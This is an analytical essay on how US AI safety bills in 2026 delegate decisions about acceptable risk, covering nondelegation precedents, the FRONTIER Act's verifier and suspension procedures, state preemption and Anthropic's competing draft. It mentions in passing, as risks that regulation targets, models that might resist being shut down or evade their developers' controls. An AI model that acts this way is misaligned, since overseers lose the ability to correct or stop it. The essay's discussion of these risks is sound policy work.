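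Justice Kagan replied that a numerical cap might not constrain the commission. Congress could set it at $5 trillion, which would satisfy the challengers' rule but let the commission charge almost anything it liked. The word "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because Congress had identified the people the fund should help and required the services to be essential, affordable and widely used. The same reasoning applies to the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties. The Constitution does not require a numerical threshold, and including one would not by itself make a delegation valid. The list of ways in which the harm must arise probably gives officials more guidance.

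The Supreme Court also held that the commission had not handed too much power to the private company that helps calculate the charges, because the commission appoints the company's board, reviews its projections and makes the final decision. A court examining the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would probably look for similar government control over them.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". A law that told an office to issue whatever rules were "appropriate" for AI safety might therefore survive, though it would be easier to challenge than the workplace law. People use AI in almost every trade, so the office's rules would reach about as widely as the president's codes did in 1935, and an undefined "AI safety" might guide the office no better than "fair competition" guided those codes. Courts would be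 unlikely to strike down a law that defined the harms and required officials to find a significant risk before acting.

### Valid and justified are different questions

A judge who upholds a delegation has decided that Congress was allowed to make it, whereas Tucker asks whether Congress should have. The two questions overlap because the Supreme Court also wants the courts and the public to be able to tell whether an agency has followed the law. But the Court has repeatedly accepted "public interest" as a standard, which Tucker would not.

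Rehnquist's argument therefore has more force as advice to legislators than it has had as law. He wrote that elected representatives must make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks". Congress can ignore this and still pass a valid statute. Officials may then lawfully decide how many deaths are acceptable, but the fact that this is lawful gives voters no more say in the decision.

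Stricter courts would not necessarily give voters that say either. Rehnquist would have struck down the provision on toxic substances wherever officials could not identify or achieve a safe level. Until Congress acted, the secretary would have had to choose between a completely safe standard, which was impossible for benzene, and no standard. Congress could not agree on the value of a life in 1970 and might well have failed to agree again.

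### How far the precedents apply to AI

The four laws mostly left open how much of a known kind of harm to allow. Their subject matter largely determined which harms counted. OSHA deals with injuries and illnesses at work, so election fraud, for example, is clearly outside its remit. Some borderline cases were disputed, and OSHA was unsure whether damage to workers' chromosomes counted as harm if they never became ill. People who disagree about AI safety, by contrast, disagree about whether its central concern is discrimination or mass death.

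A statute that required only "AI safety" would therefore leave open a larger choice than the older laws did. The objection works better for a closed definition like the FRONTIER Act's, which settles most of the dispute about kinds of harm. The remaining questions are whether a risk is "material" and whether the benefits justify it, and OSHA and the courts have handled similar questions.

They had better evidence, however. Government researchers investigating benzene traced people who had worked at two Ohio factories in the 1940s and found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases. Laboratories could test food additives by feeding them to animals. Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a pump or valve would fail and work out which combinations of failures would release radiation.

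Nobody has a comparable method for a model that might help someone make a pathogen or might resist being shut down. There is no concentration to measure and no group of past victims to study. Defenders of the older laws can answer that the evidence was often poor in those cases too. The first report on the Ohio factories wrongly suggested that workers had breathed no more than 15 parts per million, and OSHA had not managed to draw a curve relating dose to disease before the Court ruled. When Congress wrote "adequate protection" in 1954, engineers had almost no experience with commercial reactors.

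That answer is good, but it takes time. The nuclear regulator set its safety goals 32 years after the statute, and in that time it could study reactors that changed slowly. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so officials may still be learning to assess one model after people have moved on to another. Courts are even slower. The Supreme Court ruled on benzene more than two years after OSHA issued the final rule, and then sent the question back.

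Older regulators' experience is more useful for present-day harms than for catastrophes. An official studying chatbot-related injuries or biased hiring tools can collect cases, compare their rate with the normal one and check whether use is related to harm, much as OSHA did. This method helps least with catastrophic risks, which legislators have defined most tightly.

When evidence is this poor, whether a regulator can act may depend on who has the burden of proof. The benzene ruling required the regulator to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Marshall feared that this would prevent the regulator from protecting workers before they were harmed, and an AI regulator with the same burden might never be able to act against a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Food law puts the burden on the company, which must show with reasonable certainty that an additive is safe. Wasil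 and colleagues propose a rule that would do the same for high-risk AI. Stevens accepted that Congress may assign the burden this way, but he expected it to do so in the statute.

The Delaney Clause is a reason not to go further and ban any model that ever gives dangerous help. Testers who send enough prompts will probably get a harmful answer from almost any capable model, just as better instruments found traces of carcinogens in more foods. As tests improved, such a ban would cover more models even if none had become more dangerous. A limit on how much a model adds to the danger would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

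The chemicals law offers a more practical model for drafters. Congress could require one finding about how dangerous an AI model is and a separate decision about what to do, with benefits considered only in the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would instead weigh benefits and catastrophic risk in a single comparison. A verifier who wanted to approve a valuable model could lower the risk estimate, raise the benefit estimate, or do both. If the bill required verifiers to publish the risk estimate before weighing benefits, outsiders could at least see how much danger the verifiers had accepted in exchange for those benefits. Jacewicz's work suggests, though, that people who already know the consequences of a finding may still skew it.

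## Who fills the gaps that a statute leaves

Every safety law leaves some decisions to people other than legislators. The older American laws mostly left them to agencies and judges. People drafting AI bills can choose more deliberately who makes them, and much of the argument in Washington in autumn 2026 was about that choice.

### Five drafting strategies

| Strategy | What legislators settle | What they leave open | Who usually settles it |
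|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of harms | Which harms count | How likely a harm must be, and how much risk is acceptable | Companies first, then regulators |
| General duty to take reasonable precautions | That companies must be careful | Which harms count, and which precautions are reasonable | Officials and judges |
| Separate objectives for separate bodies | Which body handles which harm | What to do when a decision helps one aim and damages another | The bodies themselves, or whoever oversees them |
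| Numerical limits on risk | How much risk is acceptable | Whether a particular model is within the limit | Testers |
| Public deliberation and periodic renewal | When to reconsider the law | Most of the substance | Whoever takes part, then a later legislature |

A closed list is the best protection against officials who would rather work on something else. Its main weakness is that it can omit dangers, and a small difference in wording can leave many people unprotected. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill*, from the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), relays Politico's account of a bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On that description, the government could not block a model because it could help someone kill 500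 people with a nerve agent. The FRONTIER Act's list, by contrast, includes chemical weapons.

A duty to take reasonable precautions can cover harms that nobody foresaw when the law passed. It might apply to the chemical plant accident that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, and perhaps to the chatbot linked to 60 suicides. Courts have also long applied such duties to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, which amounts to the ALARP test without the extra weight for safety. In the earlier epidemic example, a judge who reasoned this way would require the first safeguard but not the second, which cost more than it saved.

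The weakness of this approach is that a company may not learn what was reasonable until a court decides, usually after somebody has been hurt. Judges also look at what careful companies in the same business do, and in a young industry the leading companies have largely set that standard themselves. Legislators can avoid the wait by letting an official demand precautions in advance, but then the official decides what is reasonable.

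If legislators give each body its own objective, the public can hold it to something specific. One agency could answer for weapons and escaped models, another for discrimination and a third for children's safety. Legislators would also rank the aims, at least roughly, whenever they set the agencies' budgets. But one decision can affect several aims. Suppose a developer adds a filter so that its model refuses more questions about poisons, and the filter turns away farm workers who ask about pesticide exposure in Spanish more often than those who ask in English. The agency for weapons could count the filter as a success while the agency for discrimination opened a case over it. Majone would want elected politicians to resolve that conflict openly. Creating even one new body can also be difficult, as when opponents blocked a 2026 bill for an AI Safety Board.

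A numerical limit lets voters see the decision about how much risk is acceptable, as British ministers did with the plants on Canvey Island. A regulator could propose the number and explain it, and legislators could then vote on it. The main problem is that the risk may be hard to measure. If the limit on the risk of an epidemic were one in a million a year, two competent teams could disagree about whether the same model met it. An official who chose between the teams would be deciding how cautious to be while appearing to settle a technical point. The FRONTIER Act has numbers for casualties, damage, computing power and revenue, all of which someone can count, but none for probability.

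Public deliberation and periodic renewal suit a subject on which opinions are unsettled and evidence soon goes out of date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years. Congress would then have had to reconsider the issue with three more years of evidence. The FRONTIER Act has no such expiry date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. The public could comment on proposed regulations, but Congress would not have to vote again.

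Renewal fails when legislators are deadlocked, because the law's default then takes effect without a vote, which favours whoever prefers it. If a preemption clause lapses, states recover their powers, but if a safety mandate lapses, the regulator may stop work. Consultation is also biased towards organisations that can pay people to attend. Reporters Without Borders made this complaint when it left the talks on the European Code of Practice.

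### One model's route through the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines a closed list of harms with a good deal of delegation. Suppose a very large developer has a new model that can help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus but cannot teach a beginner to do so.

The developer makes the first value choice. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, it must publish a framework that identifies the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, and then use its assessments to decide whether to release the model. If the developer sets its threshold at the ability to teach beginners, this model passes, and the developer has decided that the model's usefulness to honest biologists justifies the danger from a rogue biologist. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and could forbid a threshold that lax, but the bill does not require any particular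 threshold. The developer must also hire an auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can get an excellent report.

A licensed independent verification organisation then judges whether the company has reduced the risk enough. The company chooses the verifier, which must report at least every six months on whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That weighing is the most important value choice in the scheme, because the verifier has to decide whose benefits count and how to compare them with deaths.

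A company whose model failed the test would not automatically have to take it off the market, but it would have to describe how it was responding to the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but none specifically for failing the test. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the test would depend largely on rules not yet written.

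A verifier has some reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But someone injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". This immunity may be necessary, since few organisations could afford insurance against a billion-dollar disaster, but it also means that a jury would seldom decide whether a verifier had been careless.

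The Under Secretary decides which organisations may act as verifiers. Each applicant submits a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. One applicant might count all of a company's revenue as a benefit, while another counts only what the public gains. If the Under Secretary licenses both, developers can hire the more lenient one. If the Under Secretary licenses only the stricter one, an official has in effect set national policy on how much risk of mass death commercial success can justify. Few voters would look for that policy in a decision about methodology.

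If the verifier concludes that the model fails the test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may then suspend the model or restrict its development, its release or the company's own use of it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need to agree with them.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which seems broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent", that disaster is close. A risk can be present even if the disaster never happens. If the virus model poses a foreseeable and material risk today, the Secretary could argue that the risk is present and therefore imminent. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and that Congress must have meant something more urgent. The whole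 emergency power could depend on which reading a court preferred.

The Secretary's test also differs from the verifier's in not mentioning benefits. A Secretary could suspend a very valuable model that its verifier had approved, or leave a model with poor safeguards on the market, since the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" act. A cautious Secretary and an optimistic one could lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same virus.

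The Secretary could suspend the model at once by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask within 10 days for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

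A federal court in Washington, D.C., would have the last word, but it could overturn a final order only if the Secretary had acted unlawfully or in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. Judges applying that standard usually ask whether an official considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. They would not decide for themselves whether the virus model was too dangerous.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a court might never review an order that lapsed first. The government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a suspension of the same length could begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. The company would still be better protected than Anthropic was, because the Secretary would have to describe the danger, give reasons for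 the order and state the conditions for lifting it.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that limit by giving another reason. A Secretary worried about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick was in June, might call the concern an export-control matter rather than one of imminent catastrophe. The company would answer that the real ground was the damage a foreign service could do with the model. Judges would then have to decide whether the government was pursuing safety or security, a distinction that ministers have easily blurred.

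### What preemption would leave to the states

When a narrow federal definition leaves people out, preemption can stop them from turning to their state legislature. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the intended targets.

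For disclosure and audits, the federal definition of catastrophic risk would limit what states can regulate. Suppose California wanted developers to publish their tests for risks of 20 or more deaths. A risk of 20 deaths falls below the federal threshold of 50 casualties, so the state could argue that Congress had left it free to act. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus covers an attack that kills 2,000 people as well as one that kills 20, so the developer could argue that California was really regulating catastrophic risk. A court would then have to use the federal threshold to decide whether California could require the disclosure.

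The bill's clause on incident reporting goes further. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and gives loss of control and catastrophic harm only as examples. Read literally, it might stop a state from collecting evidence about a harm that Congress had chosen not to cover. For example, a state might be unable to require chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users, which would usually fall outside the federal reporting duty. A court could read the clause more narrowly, since its heading refers to frontier AI and its examples are mostly grave.

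The bill preserves a good deal of state law:

- States may apply general laws that do not target AI developers.
- They may regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems, including through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law.
- They may protect minors from harm caused by AI.
- They may set rules for their own agencies' use and purchase of AI.

A state could therefore punish an employer that used a biased hiring model, or require a chatbot to check users' ages. The division is harder to apply when the same company builds a model and offers it to the public, as the leading chatbot companies do. A state may regulate the company's service as long as it imposes no substantive obligations on how the company develops, trains, evaluates or releases the model. If retraining the model was the only effective remedy for a harmful chatbot, the company could argue that the state had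 imposed such an obligation.

These exceptions roughly follow the strategy of separate bodies. A federal office would deal with catastrophe, and states would deal with most present-day harms. State attorneys general would also have a role in the federal scheme, because they could opt in to receive reports and sue companies for penalties.

The June draft would have overridden more state law. A Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Neither law is chiefly about mass casualties. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and she feared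 for laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. By July, the sponsors had limited preemption mainly to the subjects the bill itself regulates. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the bill's auditing rules in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The timing could still leave a gap. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law. Companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. For some months, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement before the federal requirement took effect.

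Congress is also slow to fix such gaps. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. A state that can't act on a new danger may have to wait for Congress, which rarely passes AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would set no limit on that wait.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 senators including Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, discussed a general duty of care for AI companies. Around the same time, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, and AI-related shares fell after the heads of several large companies called for slower development. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week.

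Early accounts of the Senate talks show how much a duty of care leaves to whoever enforces it. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) described a plan that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Three days later, a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), reported that negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) added that the draft would let the government block models and would override state AI laws.

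Those accounts differ on which harms the duty would cover. One headline referred to "known major risks" and another to catastrophe, while the second story described keeping AI tools from causing harm in general. A duty limited to known risks would lose the main advantage of a general duty, which is covering unforeseen risks. A duty to prevent any harm might include discrimination, and officials would have to decide how much effort to devote to preventing discrimination.

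On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals urged senators to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both known for warnings about extinction, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They have different priorities but agreed on who should set the standards. They did not define "safe", and they mentioned protections for children who use chatbots among further measures that deserved attention, not among their minimum demands.

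In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Together, the proposals resemble the strategy of separate objectives, because regulators would try to prevent disasters and courts would compensate individual victims.

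Anthropic's draft, which became public through Politico on 16 October, caused the sharpest argument. A company spokesperson told reporters that it was a legal version of the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had been promoting to legislators since June. The draft has the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, but it would let the government block a model only over a "foreseeable, imminent" risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

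Under Anthropic's draft, the department could not then suspend the model on its own authority. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that it would have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case of its own. The judge would decide every question, including how dangerous the virus model is, "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary decides how dangerous the model is, and a judge checks the reasoning.

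There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge first, since a judge could have required evidence before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. But courts may be slow, and few judges know much about virology or machine learning. Critics also objected to the instructions the draft would give the judge. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. If so, the instructions would favor the side opposing the block.

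Evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Purser argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

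According to Hashim, the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. He also links its caution about federal power to the government's treatment of Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections.

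The next bipartisan proposal gave more power to states. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, and create emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Republican, stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards.

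### Whether the disputes are about safety or power

Most of these disputes are about power. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft share their casualty and damage thresholds, and both borrow heavily from California's law. That common wording should have reduced the disagreement if it was mainly about what a catastrophe was, but critics of Anthropic's draft concentrated on who would certify evaluators, whether a judge should defer to officials, and what states could still do. The September letter also supports this, since groups with very different fears signed it without first agreeing on a definition.

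But choosing who decides often also means choosing how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone accepts that the virus model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being used to cause an epidemic. A Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act might call that a present risk and suspend the model. A judge under Anthropic's draft, applying the same casualty threshold, might find that nothing was imminent and leave it on sale. Campaigners who want the Secretary to decide and companies that want a judge probably both expect the Secretary to be more cautious.

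The common threshold may also make agreement look wider than it is. Drafters copied it from one bill to another, and the people who care most about discrimination or privacy had largely lost the argument over frontier bills before the autumn began. Their disagreement reappears in the fight over preemption. Haworth worried about civil rights and consumer protection, which the federal definition leaves out, so she saw the dispute over state powers as also deciding which harms the law would address.

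The people who fill the gaps will change too. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says the November elections are widely seen as a "blue tidal wave" for the Democrats, and advises AI companies to prepare for more congressional inquiries and to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Under the FRONTIER Act, those attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and sue for penalties, so an election could affect how strictly a company had to behave even if Congress left the definition of catastrophic risk unchanged.
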